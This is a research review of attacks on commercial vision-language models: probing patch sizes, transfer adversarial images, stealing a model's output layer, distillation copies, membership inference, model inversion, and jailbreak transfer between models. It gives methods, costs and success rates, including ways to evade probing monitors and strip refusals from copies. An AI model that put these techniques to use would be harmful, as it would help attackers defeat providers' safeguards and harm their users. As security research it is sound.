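One full sweep covered 40 cell sizes with 1,200 images each, which took 48,000 queries and about ten million tokens. Hu and colleagues say the pattern is visible with 200 images per size, or 8,000 queries, which would cost about $10 to $50. The attack on GPT-4o took one unpadded sweep and four padded ones, so the five smaller sweeps would cost about $50 to $250 if each covered 40 sizes. The consistency test would add several thousand queries.

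The attack assumes that the model doesn't crop images and that it treats the width and height of square images alike. An attacker can check for cropping by putting marks near an image's edges and asking the model to describe them. If the service chooses crops according to an image's content or resizes images randomly, the attack may find no consistent period. Hu and colleagues also tried GPT-4o's "high" and "auto" settings, where the service can add close-up crops, and report that the pattern persisted.

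The closed models they tested have since been superseded. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 19 February 2026 as the retirement date for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini were due to leave ChatGPT in February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026), although OpenAI kept them available to developers. Nobody seems to have published the same test on their successors. Claude 4.5 reasoned better than 3.7 but still had dips at the same cell sizes, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. A model that can zoom in on an image or run code to measure it might avoid the problem.

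### What the settings were worth to an attacker

Hu and colleagues used the resizing rules to prepare adversarial images. They altered 1,000 photographs to make a VLM describe each one as a chosen wrong object, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They developed the changes on three public image encoders and relied on the changes carrying over to the commercial models, as often happens when models share weaknesses. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4.1 judged that the commercial model's description matched only the chosen object.

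The targeted versions applied the target model's resizing rule while preparing each image and favoured changes that failed under the other model's rule. The first two rows show methods from earlier work.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| AnyAttack | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, without the resizing rules | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
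| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Knowing the rules clearly helped when the target was GPT-4o. The attack's success rate rose by eight percentage points on GPT-4o and fell by two thirds on Claude. But the attack already worked on 78.5% of images without this knowledge, so most of its success didn't depend on knowing the rules.

The results for Claude are less impressive than the paper suggests. Success rose from 13.5% to 18.5%, but the images aimed at Claude still fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as they fooled Claude. This contradicts Hu and colleagues' claim that this version "flips the dominance" between the two models.

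It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on knowing the exact settings, because the paper doesn't report an attack prepared with a deliberately wrong resizing rule, or one that uses the target's rule but isn't designed to fail on the other model. The attack's formula doesn't use the patch size directly, so patch size could matter only where a resizing rule rounds an image's dimensions to a multiple of it. The experiment therefore shows some value in knowing how a service resizes images, which providers partly publish, but little in knowing the patch size.

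### Settings compared with behaviour

Recovering a setting and copying a model's behaviour give an attacker very different things for the same number of queries. Choosing one patch size from 20 candidates yields a little over four bits of information, and knowing only that GPT-4o uses 512-pixel images and 16-pixel patches doesn't give the attacker a model that can answer questions about photographs. If the attacker sent 48,000 photographs instead, at the earlier estimate of one cent each, the replies would cost $480 and provide 48,000 training examples for a copy.

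Recovering a setting has the advantage that the result, such as P = 16, is either exactly right or wrong, whereas a copy only approximates the victim model.

The settings might also help a copier choose a starting model. Knowing the victim's resolution would let the copier avoid encoders that lose details the victim can read. The patch size narrows the choice much less, because many encoders use 14 or 16 pixels. No published experiment seems to have measured whether matching either setting produces a better copy.

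### Proposed fixes

Hu and colleagues suggest randomising how the service prepares images. For instance, shifting each image by a random number of pixels would usually move the grid's borders into the patches, so the dips would mostly disappear. But customers use a predictable resizing rule to match coordinates to their own images, so a provider that added random shifts would have to correct the coordinates before returning them.

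They also suggest dividing the image with convolutional layers. If these layers process overlapping windows, some windows will straddle a border wherever it falls. This would address the miscounting itself, but the provider would have to change and retrain the encoder.

A third suggestion is to monitor queries for signs of probing. Thousands of coloured grids sent with the same question should be easy to notice, though an attacker could spread them across accounts or mix them with ordinary images. The paper doesn't test any of these defences.

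### An earlier attack on the output layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known recovery of private information from a commercial language model. The attack recovered the final-layer weights of two OpenAI text models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total.

A language model's final layer takes a list of h numbers, g, and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

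z = Wg

The l scores in each list can't vary freely, because l is much larger than h, the model's width. If h were 2 and l were 3, every list of scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and any two lists pointing in different directions would determine that plane. In a real model, the attacker collects scores for more than h random prompts and counts the independent directions among them, which gives h.

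From the same scores, the attacker can recover W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix G. Replacing W with WG and g with G⁻¹g leaves every score unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which pair the model uses.

OpenAI's interface didn't return the scores directly. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. By adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i, the attacker could push it into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice, R. If y is the logarithm that the interface returned, then

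z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query gave this difference for four tokens, and repeating it with other tokens recovered the remaining scores.

Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They didn't extract those models' final layers, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

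The final layer is a small part of a model. In the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model, it has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering this layer, and left open whether such attacks are a greater threat than training a copy on a model's answers.

They also saw no obvious way to reach the layers below. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that many of the weights in those layers can't be inferred from the model's answers. In a toy model whose inputs varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions, 87.5% of the weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. That share follows from the choice of 8 directions, so it doesn't apply to commercial models. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models to future work.

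OpenAI and Google made the attack harder or more expensive by changing their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about it. As one defence, the paper proposes refusing requests that use both a bias and token probabilities, because having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. An attacker can still use the bias alone to adjust the scores until the model's chosen token changes, then work out the original score differences from the adjustments.

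The language half of a VLM ends in the same kind of layer, so the attack could work there if the service accepts a bias and, preferably, returns token probabilities. Images would only be another way to vary the prompt, and the recovered matrix wouldn't reveal anything about the vision encoder. The grid test can provide some information about the encoder even when a service returns only text.

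## What a copy acquires and what it misses

A copy acquires the victim model's writing style long before it acquires much of the victim's knowledge. How much it acquires beyond style depends on what the victim's answers contain and what the copy could already do. For several properties, including refusals and memorised data, the best measurements come from text-only models or image classifiers.

### Style before knowledge

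In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open text-only models on ChatGPT's answers, collected from public sources such as conversations that users had shared. The models had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

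The style measurements help explain those ratings. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling.

| Measure of style | LLaMA before copying | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
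| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Factual accuracy, however, fell. On Natural Questions, a test of facts about people and things with Wikipedia entries, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before copying and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The crowd workers had apparently missed many of the errors. The radiology copy similarly wrote like a radiologist but missed most of the findings.

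Copying a narrow skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write a fairly small transfer set of 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions. Training on this set raised the same model's score from 20 to 27, which closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. The seven-billion-parameter model rose from 17 to 22.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Scores rose steadily with the size of the starting model, while adding more general ChatGPT data helped little and sometimes lowered them. On this view, a copier whose starting model is nearly as capable as the victim can cheaply acquire the victim's style, but a copier with a much weaker model can't match the victim's abilities by fine-tuning on its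 answers.

### What reasoning distillation has changed

The 2023 copies learned mostly from ordinary chat answers. DeepSeek later showed that a smaller model's reasoning could improve greatly after fine-tuning on a reasoning model's worked solutions. This result left open whether the smaller model would reason like the reasoning model on new problems or revert to its earlier behavior.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tested this on three distilled text models. They had each student solve competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions, then split its solutions into sentences. For every sentence they calculated how probable it was under three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. To compare sentences of different lengths, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

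p(sentence) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.7 and the original student gives it 0.2, the distilled student probably got that sentence from the teacher. If both give it 0.3 and the distilled student gives it 0.8, distillation has strengthened a habit the student already had.

Together, these two kinds made up more than 70% of the sentences on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a solution, where the student analysed the question and planned its approach. In the LIMO-v2 model, correct solutions contained more teacher sentences early on and more strengthened habits later. In the two smaller models, strengthened habits were more common in wrong solutions, so distillation also reinforced some unhelpful habits.

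Liu and colleagues found a correlation between teacher sentences and correct answers, but the sentences may not have caused the correct answers, since an easy problem might produce both. Still, on unfamiliar problems the students wrote sentences that they would have been unlikely to write before training, which goes beyond copying lists and tone. The 2023 conclusion is therefore too broad. A modest transfer set still seems a poor way to acquire broad factual knowledge, but worked solutions can teach methods. The newer students also started from much better models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the teacher's answers.

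A copied method gives a VLM the right answer only if the VLM also reads the image accurately. For example, a copy might learn from the victim to read the height of every bar in a chart and subtract each from the next. If it reads a height of 40 as 46, its answer will be wrong even though it subtracts correctly.

### The limit set by the vision encoder

The copy learns from text replies what to say about an image, but it can base its own replies only on what its vision encoder captures. If two images yield the same visual tokens after any resizing and encoding, the copy must assign the same probabilities to every possible reply about them.

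Suppose the images are receipts 896 pixels high with digits 12 pixels high. If a copy shrinks them to a height of 224 pixels, the digits become 3 pixels high. If the copy then can't distinguish a 3 from an 8, and both are equally common, the best it can do is give each a probability of 0.5. Its average loss on that digit will be at least −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, however many answers the copier buys.

More generally, if X is the image, U the question and Y the victim's reply, the lowest average loss per reply that a copy can reach is

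H(Y | E(X), U) = H(Y | X, U) + I(Y; X | E(X), U)

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the reply. The last term, I, is the information about the reply that the image contains but the copy's visual tokens don't. Buying more answers helps the copy to approach this minimum but doesn't lower it. Training the encoder can lower it, unless resizing has already destroyed the detail.

Two different images rarely produce exactly the same tokens, so a faint trace of the digit may survive. The copier may still have too few examples to teach the language model to use it. From the copy's outputs alone, this is hard to tell apart from a detail that the encoder has lost.

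Shen and colleagues' radiology experiment gives a rough idea of how much the encoder matters. The copy that kept the victim's vision encoder came closer to the victim's RadGraph score than the copy with a different encoder. But the two copies also had different language models, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference. A better test would be to train several copies on one transfer set, changing only the encoder, and to score questions about small details separately from questions about the whole scene.

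The strongest results for visual recognition still come from the CLIP copies. Classifiers built on them were at least 93% as accurate as those built on the original, but the copies learned from vectors instead of sentences. Visual reasoning is harder to assess, and LLaVA's score relative to GPT-4 combines reasoning with description.

A copy can outperform its victim. Zhao and colleagues mention an attack on text models in which the copies did so. A VLM copy could do the same on fine print if its encoder kept details that the victim's encoder lost, but it would need a source other than the victim's wrong answers to learn to read them.

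### Invented objects and shared mistakes

VLMs sometimes describe things that aren't in the image, which researchers call hallucination. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of a toy tractor as a real tractor with a plow on a snowy road. The toy had a bucket at the front, not a plow, and was on a backyard path.

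If a copier trained on that caption, "snowy" would be a target like any other word. Suppose the copy gives "snowy" a probability of 0.05 and the correct word, "backyard", 0.60. The slope of the loss is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 with respect to the score of "snowy" and +0.60 with respect to the score of "backyard", so training raises the wrong word's score and lowers the right one's. These changes are large because the copy disagreed with the victim, even though the copy was right.

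One bad caption among 100,000 does little harm, but errors that follow a pattern can damage the copy. If the victim model calls every front bucket a plow, the copy can learn to do the same. If the victim adds a dog to its captions for one in ten photographs of empty parks, the copy can't predict from the image which captions will mention one. It minimizes its training loss by assigning a 10% probability to a dog in any empty park, so it will sometimes report a dog that isn't there.

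Correct captions can also cause hallucination. If they mention details that the copy's encoder can't register, the copy can learn to guess them. Gudibande and colleagues raise the same concern about text models, which may learn to make facts up when trained on facts they don't know. Their 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions fell from 20 to 15, which is consistent with this, although they attribute such drops to the mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. They also thought VLMs trained on OpenAI's outputs would probably have similar failings.

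To measure the effect in a VLM, a copier could count the objects the model mentions that aren't in the image, before and after training on the victim's captions. Training the same starting model on human captions of the same images, of similar length, would show how much of any increase came from the victim. Length matters because a longer description gives the model more chances to invent objects.

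The copy may also repeat the victim's wrong answers to questions, and the raw agreement rate is a poor guide to how often. If two unrelated models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and make their mistakes at random, they will agree on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65%

of the questions. Real models agree more often, because some questions mislead nearly all of them. The useful comparison is therefore with the starting model. If it agreed with the victim on 72% of questions and the copy agrees on 85%, copying added 13 points, some of them because the copy now gets more questions right. Looking only at the questions that the victim got wrong removes that part. For text models, Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that copies also share the victim's weakness to adversarial inputs.

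### Whether refusals survive

In its February post, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The post includes no test of this claim and no refusal rates for Claude or the models that Anthropic says competitors trained on Claude's answers.

A copy will probably lose some of the original's safeguards. A provider can protect its service by filtering requests and replies and by watching accounts for misuse, but a copy can't acquire these protections because they aren't part of the model. A copy can learn the model's own refusals from examples, but copiers often delete refusals from the transfer set, and someone collecting answers about coding and tool use would receive few anyway.

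The best contrary evidence comes from Gudibande and colleagues, who tested their copies on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to lead models into offensive language. The copies produced less toxic text than their starting models and learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. In this case, ChatGPT's safety behavior carried over even though the researchers were trying to copy ChatGPT in general, not its safety training specifically.

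That result may not hold for bioweapons, because avoiding offensive language is easier than recognising a dangerous request disguised as coursework. The starting models, GPT-2 and LLaMA, were also plain language models without a chatbot's safety training, so copying could not have weakened their refusals much. A copier today would probably start from a model that already refuses some requests, and further fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when all the new examples are harmless.

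Turning a language model into a VLM involves this kind of fine-tuning. LLaVA, for instance, was made by fine-tuning the language model Vicuna on conversations about pictures. Images also give users another way to make harmful requests. A model that learned to refuse a typed request may not refuse the same words in a photograph, because they reach the language model as visual tokens. A VLM copy can therefore refuse harmful requests less reliably than the public model it started from, regardless of whether the victim would refuse them.

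The training method may matter as well. In 2024, Liang and colleagues proposed alignment-aware extraction for text models. Their method uses the victim's answers to decide which of the copy's own answers to reward. This is closer than plain imitation to how developers train a model to be helpful and harmless. It might also transfer the victim's preferences better, but it can only transfer a preference for refusing if the queries bring it out.

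A copier can also add safety training. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive queries, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such topics. So a distilled model may well have restrictions, though not the ones Anthropic would choose. Anthropic's claim is plausible for copiers who discard refusals and add nothing in their place, but it lacks evidence as a general statement about distillation, and the toxicity result counts against it.

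### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the transfer set may not remove everything a copier wants to leave out. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. For example, they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

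*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They did not find it between models that started from different weights. A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why sharing the same starting weights would matter.

Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. For a small change Δ, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step of size η on the squared difference (halved for convenience) then moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

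Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

More recent experiments suggest that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small text models from the Pythia and OLMo families, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In the table, a run counts as a transfer if the student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any of the comparison students, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among the runs that counted.

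| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

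"Initial weights" here means the random numbers from which a model's original training begins. Even the 19% is well above chance, which would rarely produce more than about 2%, but a rise of 0.8 points is very small compared with 35.3.

To find what carries the trait, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often each number appeared in the teacher's output. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A copier who reads such data for signs of the trait won't find any. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links the effect to LoRA's small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often pick up related traits along with the teacher's own.

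These experiments used text, and most of the traits were simple preferences. A company that copies Claude or Gemini starts from a different model, so it should expect little of this transfer. The risk is greater for someone who copies a specialist VLM built from the same public model as their own. They might inherit quirks that no filter could catch, along with any the developer added on purpose.

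### Whether a copy reveals the victim's training data

A copier never sees the images the victim was trained on, but the victim's answers may still reveal something about them. Researchers usually check for this with membership inference, or deciding whether a particular item was in the training set.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tried it on distilled image classifiers, small language models and classifiers for tables of data. The attacker trains many models in advance, about half of them with the item in the teacher's training set and half without it. These show how a model tends to score the item in each case. For a new model that gives the item the score s, the attacker calculates

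Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

where p_in and p_out say how likely that score is with and without the item. A large Λ suggests that the item was in the training set.

Distillation lowered the attack's average accuracy but gave many items almost no protection. For 5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points when the attacker had the student instead of the teacher. The teacher's answers about other pictures had revealed which pictures it was trained on. In one case, predictions on ten other images were enough to tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the training set. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to classify them as birds.

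Jagielski and colleagues gave their students the teacher's full list of probabilities, which can show that a red object looked slightly like a bird, while a caption such as "a red car" leaves that out. Their attack also requires training about 100 models for comparison, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large VLM.

Attackers have therefore tried simpler methods that query the original VLM directly. Li and colleagues ask the VLM to describe an image, then use CLIP to score how well the description fits. They assume that a VLM describes images from its training set more accurately than other images, so they classify an image as a member of the training set if its score is above the average for a sample of images known not to be in it.

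On LLaVA-1.5 this gave an AUC of 0.821. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the threshold set so that 5% of non-members were wrongly flagged, the attack found 33.7% of the members. At that threshold, if one in 100 of the images an auditor checks is a member, only about 6% of the flagged images would be members. The AUC was 0.736 for GPT-4 and 0.738 for Claude 3 Haiku, on 200 images each, but neither model's developer has published a list of its training images to confirm which were members.

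The 0.821 probably reflects the test images more than LLaVA's memory. The members came from COCO, a collection gathered from the photo site Flickr before 2014, while the non-members were Flickr photographs from after January 2024. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a program can tell the two groups apart without querying a VLM.

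| Method | Uses the VLM's answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 0.821 |
| Counting the kinds of objects in each image (Zhu and colleagues) | No | 0.820 |
| Comparing image embeddings (Miyamoto and colleagues) | No | 0.949 |
| Image classifier trained on 300 examples (Zhu and colleagues) | No | 0.991 |

Zhu and colleagues then compared two groups of images that had all been in the training set. One of the older attacks still separated the two groups on LLaVA-1.5 with an AUC of 0.848, so it was detecting something other than membership. When they drew members and non-members at random from COCO, no attack reached an AUC of 0.60 on any of four VLMs. Miyamoto and colleagues trained their own VLM entirely on public data so that they knew which images were in its training data. On 6,000 matched images, existing attacks did about as well as guessing. Neither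 study tested Li and colleagues' attack, which came out later, but it would need to pass the same kind of test before the 0.821 could count as evidence of memorisation.

Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' internal vectors, but this access barely helped, and most of the classifiers still had AUCs below 0.65. A copier who has only a copy's weights should do no better, because the copy learned about the victim's training images indirectly, through the victim's answers.

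Membership inference, which tests whether particular data was used to train a model, is hard to carry out on large VLMs, probably in part because their developers usually train on each image only once. It becomes feasible when a developer fine-tunes a model over the same images many times, when the attacker has an image's original text, or when the attacker tests for a whole collection instead of a single image. A hospital that fine-tunes a VLM many times over the same few thousand scans therefore has more reason to worry than the developer of a general model.

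### Rebuilding private images from a copy

Model inversion is a more ambitious attack that tries to reconstruct a training image. In *Model Inversion Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open VLMs on photographs of faces, each paired with the question "Who is the person in the image?" and the person's name as the answer. The attacker has the model's weights and the name, and tries to recover the face.

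Searching through all possible images would be hopeless, so the attacker uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers, w, into a realistic face. The generator learned from public photographs. The attacker then adjusts w to make the model as likely as possible to answer with the right name. In the basic version, the search minimises

L(w) = −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | t, G(w), y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where t is the question and y₁, …, yₘ are the tokens of the name. The most successful version concentrated on whichever tokens the model still found unlikely. Human judges put the success rate of the reconstructions at 75.31%. The attack aims for a face that represents the person, which need not match any one training photograph.

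Nguyen and colleagues attacked the models that had been trained on the private photographs. A copier has a different model, which learned only from the victim's answers. If D is the private data, A the victim's answers and R the reconstruction, information can reach R only through A, so

I(D; R) ≤ I(D; A)

as long as the copier's queries and public images reveal nothing about D by themselves. The copy's weights may make a clue in the answers easier to find, but they can't contain a clue that the answers didn't.

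This limit is loose, since 100,000 replies of up to 650 bytes each could hold 65 million bytes, enough for many photographs. The stronger protection is that answers about other images usually reveal very little about the private ones. Suppose a victim model has learned a patient's face and name, and the copier sends it photographs of strangers. The copy can't connect the name with a face unless the victim labels a stranger's photograph with the patient's name. In that case, the copier can learn roughly what the patient looks like from the stranger's photograph. If the copier already has the patient's photograph and sends it, inverting the copy gives back a face the copier already had.

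Text leaks more easily because a model can reproduce it word for word. Zhao and colleagues note that language models are most likely to memorise unusual or distinctively formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers. If a VLM's reply includes a patient's memorised phone number, the number enters the transfer set, where the copier can read it without training a copy.

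## Using a copy to prepare attacks on the original

An attacker who has a copy's weights can calculate how each small change to an image would affect the copy's answer. The original's interface doesn't reveal this information. An image that fools the copy may fool the original too. In one experiment on text-only models, attacks on a model worked better after the attacker had trained a copy on that model's harmless answers. The case that copying helps attackers is weaker for VLMs, because attackers can already cause many errors without a copy by using public image encoders.

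### Why an attacker needs gradients

Suppose an attacker wants a VLM to describe a photograph of a dog as a lorry. The attacker has to find tiny changes to the pixel values that together produce this description. A small image has about 150,000 of these values, and anyone who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient for all of them in one backward pass through the network.

An attacker with only black-box access who tested each value separately would need more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient, or about $1,500 at the earlier estimate of one cent per image. Most of those queries would return the same words, because one tiny change to an image rarely alters the sentence the model produces. Practical query-based attacks need fewer queries, but they still have to query the victim repeatedly for every image.

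A transfer attack avoids this by preparing the image on surrogates, which are models whose weights the attacker holds. The standard objective is to find the change δ that gives the smallest average loss over K surrogates:

minimise (1/K) Σₖ Lₖ(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image, y is what the attacker wants the victim model to detect, and Lₖ is the loss on surrogate k. For an image encoder, Lₖ can be one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered image and a picture showing y. Averaging over several surrogates favours changes that work on all of them. The limit ε keeps the changes hard to notice. A common choice, 16/255, allows each pixel value to change by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

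### When a change carries over

The attack works on the victim only if the changes that lower the surrogates' loss also lower the victim's. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pixel value affects the victim's loss equally and that the attack moves each one by ε. Let a be the share of pixel values for which the gradients of the surrogates' loss and the victim's loss have the same sign. The attack then has 2a − 1 times the effect of one calculated on the victim itself. If the signs agree for half the values, as they would by chance, the effects of the changes cancel out. Agreement on 55% gives a tenth of the full effect, and agreement on 75% gives half.

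An attack that fools a copy should be more likely to fool the original if the two models have similar internal representations. If both detect wheels similarly, the same changes to the pixels should make both detect a wheel that isn't there. A copy might learn to represent images as the original does, but training on the original's answers doesn't guarantee it.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tested how well attacks transfer between four models that match images with captions. Two were versions of CLIP. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, combine image and text information more closely. An attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. It succeeded if the model ranked a correct caption first for the original image but no longer did after the attack. Yu and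 colleagues' method tries to remove the part of the gradient that is specific to the surrogate, and also changes one word of the caption.

| Surrogate and method | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, plain image attack | 92.2% | 24.5% | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| ALBEF, Yu and colleagues' method | 100.0% | 97.7% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| CLIP (transformer), plain image attack | 3.3% | 4.8% | 69.6% | 13.5% |
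| CLIP (transformer), Yu and colleagues' method | 61.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% |

Both methods transferred better between related models than between unrelated ones. But attacks prepared on ALBEF with the new method fooled the unrelated CLIP models about three times as often as the plain attack fooled TCL, a model related to ALBEF. An attacker may therefore gain more from a better method than from a more similar surrogate.

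### The evidence from distilled text models

The most direct test of using a copy to prepare an attack involved jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) began by comparing 20 open text-only models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,329 known jailbreak prompts, collected ten responses to each prompt, and had another model score every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

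To compare the models' internal representations, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the nearest internal vectors. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbour pairs in two models, the similarity is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

When two models were very similar, a prompt's average score on one was always a good predictor of whether the prompt would succeed on the other. Prompts also transferred well between some dissimilar models.

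Angell and colleagues then raised the similarity by distillation. They trained each student model on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Qwen-2.5 7B was trained on answers from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B on answers from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B. To keep each student refusing harmful requests, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data, but they included none of the teacher's responses to such requests.

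Similarity rose most for the student trained on Gemma's answers, from 0.28 to 0.42. Each prompt has 100 neighbours, and two models that share s of them have a similarity of s/(200 − s), so the average overlap grew from about 44 neighbours to 59. Two other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already closely related.

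Transfer to the teacher improved in all three pairs, both for the known prompts and for new attacks prepared on the students. This held whatever score Angell and colleagues required a prompt to reach on the student. The paper shows these gains in charts but doesn't give the numbers.

This is good evidence that harmless answers can help an attacker, but the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The measure includes only prompts that work well on the student, and averages each prompt's best score from ten attempts on the teacher. A prompt with a 10% chance of working on each attempt has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. The set of included prompts can also change during training. If a student became harder to attack, only the strongest prompts would remain, and these might work better on any model.

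A useful control would be a student trained on a different teacher's answers to the same instructions. If attacks prepared on that student transferred equally well, the gain would come from fine-tuning in general, not from copying the victim. Angell and colleagues don't report this control. They say that all their models handle only text, and they leave VLMs to later work.

In the Model Mimic Attack (2024), Lukyanov and colleagues trained a copy of an image classifier and used it to prepare adversarial images. They proved that a finite number of queries is enough for the method to find images that also fool the original. A VLM that writes sentences is much harder to copy than a classifier.

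### Image jailbreaks that didn't transfer

The largest test on VLMs found almost no transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 open VLMs with different vision encoders, language models and training data. They prepared images to make a VLM answer many different harmful requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how much harmful help the responses gave.

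The images always worked on the VLM for which the researchers had prepared them, but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers also prepared a single image on eight VLMs at once, and did this for three groups of eight. Each image worked on all eight VLMs in its group and on none outside it.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested four VLMs that started from the same vision encoder, the same language model and the same random weights in the connection between them. The only difference was that three of them had seen more training data than the first. One image, prepared on the first VLM, raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the first VLM reached about 87.5%.

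Other small differences reduced the effect more. An image optimised on a VLM after one pass through its training data worked less well as training continued. After three passes, it scored about 40%, compared with 30% for an unoptimised image. There was no transfer to a VLM whose connection was trained separately before the language model.

An image prepared on eight of these near-identical VLMs scored close to the maximum on most targets. But as before, the model with separately trained connections resisted even this attack.

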